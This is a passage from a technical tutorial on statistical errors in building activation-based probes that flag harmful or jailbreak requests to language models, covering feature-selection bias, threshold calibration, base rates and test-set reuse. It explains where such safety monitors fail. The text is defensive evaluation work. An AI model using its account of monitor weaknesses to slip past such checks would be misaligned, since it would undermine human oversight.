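Regularisation does not prevent this overfitting, because it happened when the builder chose the features. The probe just described has no fitted weights, only 50 signs, and a heavily penalised logistic regression on the same features would give much the same result. Real SAE features are correlated and far from Gaussian, so the exact figures would differ.

### Why cross-validating the final fit does not help

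If a builder picks the top 50 features using all 200 prompts and then cross-validates only the logistic regression in five folds, the held-out prompts have already helped to choose the features. If a feature's class means differ by 0.46 over all 200 prompts, the expected difference within any random fifth of them is also 0.46. The equal-weight sum therefore scores about 0.99 on every held-out fold, even though the features are noise.

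The remedy is to repeat the selection inside each fold, as with every other step that learns from data. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest*, for example, ranks the genes for each of ten folds using only the other nine. Each fold may produce a different list, so the average result across folds estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the selection, rather than how well any one list works.

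Cancer researchers met this problem early because they had thousands of gene measurements and only a few dozen tissue samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, compared the two ways of cross-validating on 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes and 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129. When they cross-validated without repeating the gene selection in each fold, a rule with three genes had an error of 6.5% on the colon data and 0% on the leukaemia data. When they repeated the selection in every fold, the errors were about 15% and 5%. They also split the colon samples in half 50 times and tested a support-vector machine on the half not used to select its genes. This independent error was above 15% for every number of genes, and cross-validation with repeated selection came close to it.

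The bias was smaller for leukaemia, where the classes are easier to separate. It also nearly vanished in the colon data when Ambroise and McLachlan removed six samples with doubtful labels. They did not find this reassuring, because a dataset without its difficult cases gives a low error whichever genes the rule uses. Dropping borderline prompts from a harm dataset could hide poor feature selection in the same way.

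Neuroscientists face the same problem when they select brain regions by their response and then measure that response in the same data. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, a 2009 paper by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, named this practice "double dipping". It reports that widely used methods, applied to pure noise, produced spurious effects both in measurements taken one at a time and in patterns across many of them. In a simulation by the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, a region's true responses to two conditions were identical, but the difference between them was significant at p < 0.01 when the region was chosen on the same data. Choosing the region on independent data removed the distortion.

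Choosing k on the validation split causes a milder version of this bias, as *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* points out, because the winning k scores well partly by luck on those samples. The chosen probe's validation score therefore tends to overstate its performance, and the builder needs a test set that was not used to make the choice.

### Shrinkage on new data

Features that do track harm also look better on the discovery split than on new prompts. An observed d is the true effect plus sampling error, and features whose error happened to point the right way are more likely to reach the top of the ranking. Suppose the true effects across features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. With 100 prompts per class, the variance of the true effects is 0.04 and that of the sampling error is 0.02. The expected true effect is then the observed d times

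0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02) = 2/3

so a feature with an observed d of 0.6 should show about 0.4 on new prompts. With only 25 prompts per class the factor falls to 1/3, and the same feature should show about 0.2. Recomputing d on the training split, which costs nothing extra, shows the builder how much of each effect was luck.

### Holm, false-discovery rates and knockoffs

Multiple-testing corrections limit how many noise features get onto the list. Holm's method sorts the p-values of all m features from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The probability that any noise feature passes is at most α. With α = 0.05 in the noise example, the first feature needs a p-value below 0.000003, or a |d| of about 0.67, so the largest chance effect, about 0.6, would normally fail.

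The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of noise features among those selected. With m features tested and a tolerated share q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and keeps the k features with the smallest p-values. For example, if 100 of 16,384 features have p-values below 0.00061, noise alone would account for about ten of them, and a builder with q = 0.1 keeps all 100. The method guarantees a false-discovery rate of at most q when the tests are independent or have a certain form of positive dependence.

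The choice between the two methods depends on how the feature list will be used. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) chose Holm for 24,576 features because they meant to interpret each surviving feature by hand, and a false positive would waste effort and invite a false explanation. A few noise features do less harm in a probe, since a penalised fit on separate data gives them small weights, while a strict correction may discard many weak features that would help together. With either method, the features that pass still have inflated d values, and an AUROC measured on the discovery prompts is still untrustworthy.

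Knockoffs control the false-discovery rate without a separate p-value for each feature. The method generates a synthetic copy of every feature. The copies have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do, but they carry no information about the label beyond what the originals contain. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to originals and copies together and computed, for each feature j,

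Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the weight of the original and β̃ⱼ that of its copy. For a noise feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −τ therefore estimates how many noise features have W above τ. The method takes the smallest τ for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ q

Enkhbayar's task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, not to detect harm. Using 4,096 sentences and the small model Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 SAE features at q = 0.1. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W below −τ.

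The method does not justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that about three quarters of the 512 features carry no task-relevant signal, because a feature can also go unselected when its effect is weak or when another feature already supplies the same information. The paper also treats strongly negative values of W as a sign of misleading features, although the method is designed so that noise produces negative values half the time.

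The method has practical limits for probes. Estimating the correlations reliably required more examples than features, so Enkhbayar first reduced 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activation. This filter doesn't use labels, so it causes no selection bias, but it can remove rare but informative features. The copies came from a Gaussian approximation, which fits poorly when features are mostly zero. Enkhbayar reports accuracy only on the training data, where it was 77.4%.

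### What a ranking by d misses

Ranking features one at a time takes no account of overlap. If k features each have effect d and every pair has correlation ρ within a class, their average has an effect of

d √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

Ten uncorrelated features are together 3.2 times as strong as one. If the correlation between each pair is ρ = 0.9, they are only 1.05 times as strong, even though all ten may rank at the top.

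Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results look like a case of this. They studied when GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model, fails a grammatical task, so their labels have nothing to do with harmfulness. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It succeeded on 239 of 300 such prompts and failed on 61. Of the 24,576 SAE features they compared between failures and successes, 146 passed Holm's correction and 105 had |d| above 0.8. They then fitted logistic regressions to predict failure from the top-ranked features, from all the features and from the raw activations:

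| Inputs | AUROC in five-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|
| Top feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 | 0.837 |
| Top 20 | 0.872 |
| Top 50 | 0.920 |
| Top 100 | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations (768 coordinates) | 0.929 |

Adding the second to tenth features did not improve on the first alone. The ranking used all 300 prompts and was done before cross-validation, so the results for the top 1 to top 100 features have the selection bias described above. The bias is probably small here, because chance alone would produce a largest |d| of only about 0.6 at this sample size. The last two rows don't have this bias because they involve no feature selection.

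The top feature had d = 2.93, and its automatically generated description refers to cryptographic keys. It was active almost exclusively on the 45 prompts in which the object handed over was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those and on 19 of the other 255, so the feature predicted failure by detecting a word. Removing its contribution from the residual stream did not help the model, which got 2 of the 45 right instead of 3. A feature can help detect failure without causing it, but one that detects a single word stops working when that word and failure are no longer correlated.

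Without the "keys" prompts, only five features passed Holm's correction, but 31 had a "large" |d| above 0.8. With 19 failures left, the standard error of d is about 0.24, so as many as 20 features could exceed 0.8 by chance if all 24,576 were active. A fixed cut-off on d therefore cannot replace a calculation that includes the sample size.

Another weakness is that d measures each feature alone. The second feature in the earlier LDA example had identical class means, so its d is zero and a ranking by d would discard it, even though it improved the probe.

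Rare features fare badly as well. Take a feature that takes the value 1 on 5% of harmful prompts, perhaps those about nerve agents, and 0 on everything else. It never raises a false alarm, and twenty such features for different kinds of harm could catch most harmful requests. Yet if a feature is active on a share p of harmful prompts and no benign ones, then

d = √( 2p / (1 − p) )

which is 0.32 for p = 0.05. In the example with 100 prompts per class, some 360 noise features would rank above it. To beat the largest of them it would have to be active on about 15% of harmful prompts. Collecting more data helps: with 1,000 prompts per class, a d of 0.32 is seven standard errors from zero.

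The usual p-values are also unreliable for features that are active on only a few prompts. If a feature is active on exactly five of the 200 prompts and all five are harmful, a t-test gives p ≈ 0.02, but the probability that five randomly chosen prompts all come from the same class is 0.06. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and recomputes d, avoids this error. Unequal variances can also distort the t-statistic. For the "keys" feature, the pooled formula implies t = 20, but Welch's test, which lets each class have its own variance, gave 11.4.

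Ranking features by AUROC limits the influence of extreme values, but the nerve-agent feature still ranks low because its AUROC is only 0.525. Ranking by how many times more often a feature is active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones would put it at the top, along with many noise features that happened to be active once or twice.

### L1 selection and stability

An L1 penalty chooses features jointly, so it can drop a duplicate feature and keep one that helps only in combination with others. But it is as open to selection bias as a ranking by d. A builder who picks features with an L1 fit on all the data and then cross-validates a new probe on them repeats the mistake that Ambroise and McLachlan described.

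Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) combined selection by effect size with L1 regularisation in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They standardised each SAE feature, kept the 16 to 256 with the largest difference in class means, and fitted an L1-penalised regression to those. Because they standardised by each feature's overall standard deviation, their measure equals d/√(1 + d²/4) for classes of equal size, which gives the same ranking as d. They had first removed features whose descriptions mentioned things like punctuation or code. This filter might have excluded the formatting feature in Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons probe. Feldman and colleagues' labels were the civility of remarks at council meetings, the party behind political advertisements and hostility towards out-groups in Reddit comments, not harmful requests.

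Feldman and colleagues ranked the final features by their median position across the fits with different k, so that no single fit determined the ranking. A more direct check of stability is to repeat the selection on resampled prompts and count how often each feature is selected. *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* does this across cross-validation folds and keeps only genes that appear in a minimum number of the lists. Such lists are usually unstable. Ambroise and McLachlan expected a repeated selection to share at most a few genes with the original one. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated their prompts from five different random seeds, the "keys" feature came first only once, although the model's failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. Changes at the top are unsurprising because the ten largest values of d in the original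 run were between 2.66 and 2.93, each with a standard error of about 0.19.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) made consistency a condition of selection. They looked for SAE features that predict when two Gemma 3 models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, which is again not a harm task, and split the questions 60/20/20 into discovery, validation and test sets. They ranked features by their weights in L1 probes across eight datasets. To qualify, a feature needed evidence from at least two datasets, with roughly 80% of that evidence, by weight, pointing in the same direction. It also had to pass a screen for artifacts such as the answer's letter or the prompt template. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 qualified.

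HalluSAE is an existing method that picks 100 features by their direct effect on the answer and then fits an L1 probe. An adapted version reached a mean test AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for 100 randomly chosen active features. Careful selection adds little accuracy when information about the label is spread over many features, as it seems to be here. A feature fails the artifact screen if it ranks in the top fifth on any one of four artifact scores, so 59% of all features would fail if the scores were independent. Of the features with non-zero weights in the HalluSAE probes, 95.5% failed, which is weaker evidence of a reliance on artifacts than it would be under a stricter test for what counts as an artifact.

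Stability also does not show that a feature tracks the intended property. If harmful and benign prompts differ in formatting, a formatting feature will be selected in every resample.

### Tests of features with a large d

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested what features with a large d respond to, though they studied reasoning rather than harm. They compared SAE features on 1,000 texts with step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, took each feature's maximum activation over each text's tokens, and kept the 100 features with the highest d. The average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments. With samples that large, chance would rarely produce a d above 0.2, so these differences are real.

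The researchers then inserted a few of each feature's top tokens (for example, three single words) into the ordinary texts. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active. The criterion was lenient because they took the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens and counted any rise of at least 0.2 in d. Even so, in most of the main configurations, the largest group of features showed a rise of 0.8 or more.

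For 248 of the features that did not respond, a language model (Gemini 3 Pro) tried to write ordinary text that activated the feature strongly and to paraphrase reasoning texts so that the feature stopped activating. It succeeded often enough that Ma and colleagues judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is severe, because the language model had up to ten rounds and needed only three examples of each kind to end the search. The test therefore shows that a feature can make these errors but doesn't measure how often it makes them on ordinary text. Both matter for a harm probe, because some users will deliberately rephrase their requests.

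Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAE features might tend to detect surface cues. They model a reasoning text's activation as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a part that varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. An SAE's sparsity penalty sets small components to zero. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and the varying part has a total size of about 1. Spread over 4 directions, its components are typically about 0.5, and most survive. Spread over 100 directions, they are about 0.1, and only 5% exceed the cut-off, while the cue remains intact. The model is deliberately simplified and does not cover how SAEs learn their features. If it carries over to harmful requests, which vary widely in subject and wording but share some alarming vocabulary, features chosen by d would tend to detect that vocabulary.

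Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, used effect size (d) on harmful and harmless requests to select neurons for editing a model rather than for detection. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests as reliably in languages such as Bengali as in English, while changing only "safety neurons", which are individual units in the feed-forward layers. A neuron qualified if its d was above 1.0, or if the gap between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests was more than two standard deviations above the average gap in its layer.

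The d criterion is strict enough that few neurons should pass it by chance with 50 or more requests per class, even though the paper doesn't correct for multiple testing. The gap criterion is weaker. If the gaps in a layer follow a Gaussian distribution, about 2.3% of the neurons will pass whether or not any of them are related to harm. Liang and colleagues added d because one extreme activation can inflate a mean, but a neuron needs to meet only one of the criteria, so neurons with inflated means can still be selected.

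Neuron sets for different languages overlapped less when one language had little training data. This may mean harmfulness activates different neurons in those languages, but sampling noise also reduces overlap. Comparing two sets chosen from separate English samples would show by how much.

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues compared choosing neurons by d and mean gap with choosing those that had large positive weights in a linear probe. The unedited Llama-3.2-1B gave unsafe replies to 28.3% of harmful prompts. Editing the neurons chosen by d and mean gap reduced this to 17.5%. Editing those chosen by probe weight reduced it to 14.9%, with a slightly lower score on a mathematics test (17.7% against 18.4%). The difference between the two selections is no larger than the variation they got by changing the rank of the edit, which is unrelated to the choice of neurons, so the experiment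 gives no reason to prefer d to probe weights.

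## Sampling theory of thresholds and reused test sets

After fixing a probe's features and weights, its builder must still choose a threshold and estimate how well the probe will do on new prompts, both from a limited sample of prompts. With a few hundred prompts, the realised false-positive rate can easily be half or nearly double its target. Performance measured on a test set that also guided the builder's choices will be too high.

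### Rules for setting the threshold

The rules in common use can lead to very different operating points. Take the earlier example of Gaussian scores with equal spread and d′ = 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| p above 0.5, half the training prompts harmful | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
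| p above 0.5, a fifth of the training prompts harmful | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| Maximum of Youden's index | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| Maximum F1, half the prompts harmful | 0.84 | 88% | 20% |
| Maximum F1, one prompt in 1,000 harmful | 3.12 | 13% | 0.09% |
| 95th percentile of benign scores | 1.64 | 64% | 5% |
| 99th percentile of benign scores | 2.33 | 37% | 1% |
| Lowest cost, one in 1,000 harmful, a miss as bad as 100 false alarms | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |

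The effect of the default threshold, p = 0.5, depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the training data, which the builder usually chose for convenience. Strong regularisation makes this worse because it pulls every p towards that proportion. If one-fifth of the training prompts are harmful, a heavily penalised probe may never flag a prompt at the default threshold.

Youden's index is TPR − FPR. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written posts about disasters, uses the threshold that maximises this index as its "balanced" threshold. The index does not depend on how common harmful prompts are, but F1 does, because F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and precision, and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) falls as harmful prompts become rarer. A threshold that maximises F1 on a half-harmful validation split is therefore far too low for traffic in which harm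 is rare.

A cost-weighted rule makes the trade-off explicit. If a share π of requests is harmful, the expected cost per request is

π · c_miss · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · c_alarm · FPR

where c_miss is the cost of missing a harmful request and c_alarm the cost of a false alarm. If p is accurate for live traffic, the cheapest policy is to flag a request when p exceeds c_alarm/(c_alarm + c_miss), or about 1% when a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Youden's index is the special case in which π · c_miss equals (1 − π) · c_alarm. With one harmful request in 10,000, an operator who uses it is treating one miss as equal to 9,999 false alarms.

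Operators seldom know π or the two costs, but they often know how many alarms they can handle, which favours setting the threshold from a quantile of benign scores. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It sets the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the scores of a benign calibration set, where α is the target FPR. This method needs no harmful examples, but it gives no assurance about the TPR.

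*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) compared several threshold rules on one probe, which detects errors planted in a model's arithmetic. The probe's scores separated the classes so well that the Youden threshold and the 99th percentile of clean scores nearly coincided. The choice of rule matters most when the score distributions overlap, as they do for borderline harmful requests.

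### Why the threshold needs its own data

Suppose a builder has 200 benign test prompts and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR on them at 1%. Two prompts may score above the threshold, so it sits at the third-highest benign score. A new benign prompt is equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks among the old ones, so the expected FPR on new prompts is 3/201, or 1.5%, compared with the 1% the builder reports. For a 5% target, the expected rate is 11/201, or 5.5%.

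Choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's index on the test set also inflates the measured index. In the d′ = 2 example, the best attainable value is 0.68. With 200 test prompts per class, the index measured at the chosen threshold will be, on average, roughly 0.03 higher than the same threshold would achieve on new prompts.

*SearchInject* (2026), which studies web pages planted to manipulate a language model's search, chose the detector threshold that caught the most planted pages while flagging at most 0.5% of clean ones. On the calibration data, this threshold flagged 0.498% of clean pages, just under the limit. The paper warns that this guarantees nothing about new samples, and the threshold was fixed before the test set was scored.

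Training prompts are an even worse source for the threshold. A weakly penalised probe with more weights than examples scores nearly all its benign training prompts below zero, so the 99th percentile of those scores is far too low a threshold for new prompts. Goel and colleagues instead used out-of-fold scores, where each prompt is scored by a probe fitted without it. This saves data, but the threshold then comes from slightly different probes than the one in use.

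### Calibration error

Even with separate calibration data, the threshold inherits sampling error. With n benign calibration prompts and a target of α, the realised FPR has a standard deviation of about

√( α(1 − α) / n )

For 200 prompts and a 5% target, the standard deviation of the realised false positive rate is 1.5 percentage points, and the realised rate will usually lie between about 3% and 9%. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard deviation.

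*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) measured this spread on a detector of watermarked output. Across 20 random splits into 200 and 800 examples, a target FPR of 5% gave measured FPRs from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The formula predicts 1.7 points when it includes the sampling error of the evaluation data.

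The TPR varies more than the FPR, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points in that experiment. Near a low-FPR threshold, harmful scores are much denser than benign ones, so a small shift in the threshold changes the TPR more than the FPR. In the d′ = 2 example, each point of FPR corresponds to about 3.6 points of TPR at a 5% target and about 14 at a 1% target. With 200 calibration prompts and a 1% target, the TPR therefore has a standard deviation of roughly 10 points.

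Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of benign and malicious reference prompts. On one family of attacks against Llama-2, its TPR rose from 11% to 100% as the realised FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attack prompts shared one underlying request and differed mainly in a suffix, so their scores were close together. A 2.2-point shift in FPR is well within the error expected when calibrating a threshold on 200 prompts.

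An operator who needs assurance that the FPR stays below its target has to set the threshold higher than the plain quantile. A general bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR is no more than the target plus

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

for m safe calibration prompts. With m = 200 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 9.6 points, so a 5% target guarantees only 14.6%.

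*VoteAlign* (2026), which detects adversarially altered images, uses a tighter rule. It sorts the n calibration scores and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k is the smallest rank r for which

Σᵢ (n choose i) (1 − α)ⁱ αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, with i running from r to n

The true FPR then exceeds α with probability at most δ. For n = 200 and α = δ = 0.05, k is 196, so only four calibration prompts score above the threshold instead of ten. The higher threshold reduces the TPR in the d′ = 2 example from about 64% to 52%. The guarantee holds only for prompts drawn from the same population as the calibration set.

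### What no false alarms can prove

If a probe raises no false alarms on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the result rules out only FPRs above 1.2% at 95% confidence. With a true FPR of f and independent prompts, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% at f = 1.2%. For n prompts with no false alarms, the upper bound is close to 3/n, so establishing an FPR below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

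The same arithmetic limits the rule in *VoteAlign*. With δ = 0.05, the rule can use a calibration score as the threshold only if the calibration set has at least 59 prompts for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

A smaller set can support a weaker claim. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), on hidden signals in generated text, set its threshold at the highest of 512 calibration scores. Any of 513 exchangeable examples is equally likely to score highest, so a new one exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/513, or 0.19%. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. For the set actually drawn, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.58%.

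Both calculations assume independent prompts. But XSTest's safe prompts come in ten types of 25, and a probe that misjudges one homonym may misjudge others. If errors within a type have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured FPR grows by a factor of 1 + 24ρ. At ρ = 0.1 this factor is 3.4, so the 250 prompts carry about as much information as 74 independent ones.

Label errors also limit how low an FPR can be measured. If 0.5% of the test prompts labelled benign are harmful and the probe catches 90% of those, they add 0.45 percentage points to the measured FPR. Verifying an FPR of 0.1% then requires checking the flagged prompts by hand.

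### Base rates

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are:

precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. A million requests contain 100 harmful ones, of which the probe flags 90. It also flags 9,999 benign requests, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. If the FPR were 0.1%, there would be 1,000 false alarms and 8.3% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%, and confirming a rate that low would take more than 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

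Adding a second check on flagged requests is usually easier than achieving such a low FPR. Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged request is harmful by TPR/FPR. Two checks in sequence, each with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, raise the odds from 1/9,999 to about 0.81, which gives a precision of 45% and a combined TPR of 81%. These figures assume that the checks make independent errors within each class. A second probe on the same activations would probably share many of the first probe's false alarms and so help much less.

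AUROC, TPR and FPR do not depend on the proportion of harmful prompts, but precision does. A test set that is half harmful can therefore measure the first three well and still give a precision very different from that on live traffic. At a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, for example, precision on this test set would be about 99%.

### The best of many probes

AUROC also has sampling error. A standard approximation for n₁ harmful and n₀ benign prompts and a true AUROC of A is

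SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random harmful prompts both outscore the same benign one, and Q₂ the chance that one harmful prompt outscores two benign ones. For 200 prompts per class and A = 0.90, the standard error is 0.016.

If a builder tests 100 probes that all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and reports the best, its measured AUROC will be about 0.94, because the largest of 100 independent Gaussian errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Probes tested on the same prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors in their AUROC estimates are correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the upward bias by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.8 the best probe's AUROC is overstated by about 0.018. That is still as large as many of the differences between methods that papers report.

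A hundred probes is not many. Trying 32 layers, three ways of pooling and six values of C gives 576 combinations, for which the bias is about 0.05 with independent errors and 0.022 at ρ = 0.8. The builder reuses the test set whenever its results influence any of these:

- the layer or the pooling method
- C, or the number of features k
- the random seed
- the filter that removes ambiguous or mislabelled prompts
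- the threshold
- the decision to stop improving the probe

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) also discusses decisions that an analyst makes informally after looking at results. These are hard to correct for because nobody knows what the analyst would have tried if the results had been different.

Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 seeds per model and compared the results with those from the seeds in its released code. By mean AUROC, the released seed ranked first for three of the four models and second for the fourth. A seed chosen without regard to results would rank first about one time in 50. Tehabsim and colleagues do not infer how the developers picked the seeds. In this code, the seed also determines which attack prompts are sampled for the evaluation, so a favourable seed can mean an easier test.

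Selecting the probe with the best score still makes sense when the probes really differ. If their true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.016 and the measurement errors are independent with the same standard deviation, about half of the winner's lead is real. Reporting the winning score as an estimate of performance is a mistake because the rest of the lead is measurement error.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured both effects by reanalysing published tuning runs. In one set of experiments, each run tried 500 random configurations on a two-class dataset. For an elastic-net classifier, the closest of their methods to a linear probe, their fitted model implies that the winner's validation AUROC was too high by these amounts:

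| Examples | Validation method | Overstatement of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | single 80/20 split | 0.052 |
| 500 | five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.023 |
| 5,000 | single 80/20 split | 0.026 |

Across all the studies, about 10% of the runs in which tuning had found a real improvement at some point still ended on a configuration that did worse on test data than their starting one. Selecting by AUROC or accuracy was generally riskier than selecting by cross-entropy, so cross-entropy is worth considering for small validation sets even when only the ranking matters, although elastic nets were the least affected of the classifiers.

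### Nested cross-validation

When there are too few prompts for fixed splits, nested cross-validation tests each probe on prompts that were not used to choose its settings. The builder divides the data into, say, five outer folds and holds one out. On the other four, the builder runs the entire procedure, including feature selection and an inner cross-validation to choose the layer, pooling, C and k, then scores the probe once on the held-out fold. The builder does this for each outer fold and averages the five scores. With 30 configurations, five inner folds and five outer folds, this takes 750 inner fits, which is practical for logistic regressions on stored activations.

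The five outer probes may use different layers and features, so the builder runs the procedure once more on all the data to get a single probe for use.

However, the scores of the outer folds are not independent. Tsatsos used Student's t distribution to compute 95% intervals from eight fold results, but called them "nominal" because any two folds shared six of their seven training groups. Such intervals are too narrow, and one dataset is not enough to estimate by how much. Nesting also does not help if a builder sees a disappointing outer score, switches from mean to maximum pooling and reruns everything, because the outer folds have then influenced the choice of pooling.

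### The reusable holdout

The simplest protection against such choices is a test set that the builder uses only once. Dwork and colleagues developed a way to reuse held-out data and showed why it was needed with an experiment on synthetic data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard error (0.01) in each, then combined 500 of them by voting. The resulting classifier's measured accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

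The selection rule determines the size of the error. Random correlations that exceed one standard error average about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. The votes of 500 such attributes shift the total by 7.6 toward the correct label, against a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4, so the total favours the correct label with probability Φ(7.6/22.4), or 63%. The holdout set had 10,000 examples, far more than most harm datasets, but the analyst had consulted it once for each of 10,000 attributes.

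Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout data:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on the training and holdout sets and compares the difference with a tolerance T plus random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, the algorithm returns the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set.
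4. If it is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout value plus noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. The number of valid queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of queries that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as a weakness and proposes a mechanism that returns only yes or no.

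Most probe builders have too little data for the guarantee to apply. For 100 queries, a budget of ten, a tolerated error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's constants require about 55 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use and ran their experiment with looser settings, including T = 0.04. Even that tolerance is as large as the bias from picking the best of 100 independent probes on 200 prompts per class. Collecting a few hundred new test prompts is usually a better use of effort.

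### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Researchers have reused some image benchmarks for a decade with surprisingly little damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split this drop into an adaptivity gap from reuse, a distribution gap between the old and new images, and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop.

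If reuse had caused the drop, recent models, which had benefited from more tuning on the old test set, should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10 the best model lost 2.9 points and one of the weakest lost 12.5. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder to classify.

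Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, allows a cleaner comparison because it randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part that decides the final ranking. *The Ladder* (2015) notes that contestants often complained of inflated public scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, one with over 35,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

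Deliberately tuning a model to a public test score can still hurt its performance on held-out data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to detect Higgs bosons in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth in the private one.

Researchers have offered several reasons for the small effects. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar errors, which lowers the effective number of attempts, as in the calculation with ρ = 0.8. It also notes that a test set can be reused more when models are more accurate. Schneider and colleagues cite a theoretical result that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), reuse is also of little concern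 with 10,000 or more test examples, unless researchers design each model after seeing the scores of earlier ones.

Harm probes share some of this protection, since probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors. But harm probes have only two classes, and their test sets are often small. At ρ = 0.8, the bias from picking the best of 100 probes would be 0.018 with 200 prompts per class and under 0.004 with 5,000. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. Most of their outliers had tiny test sets. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. A test set of 450 prompts in 18 types seems closer to those outliers than to ImageNet.

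### A protocol for the splits

The builder can avoid most of these errors by giving each part of the data one job and fixing the order in advance:

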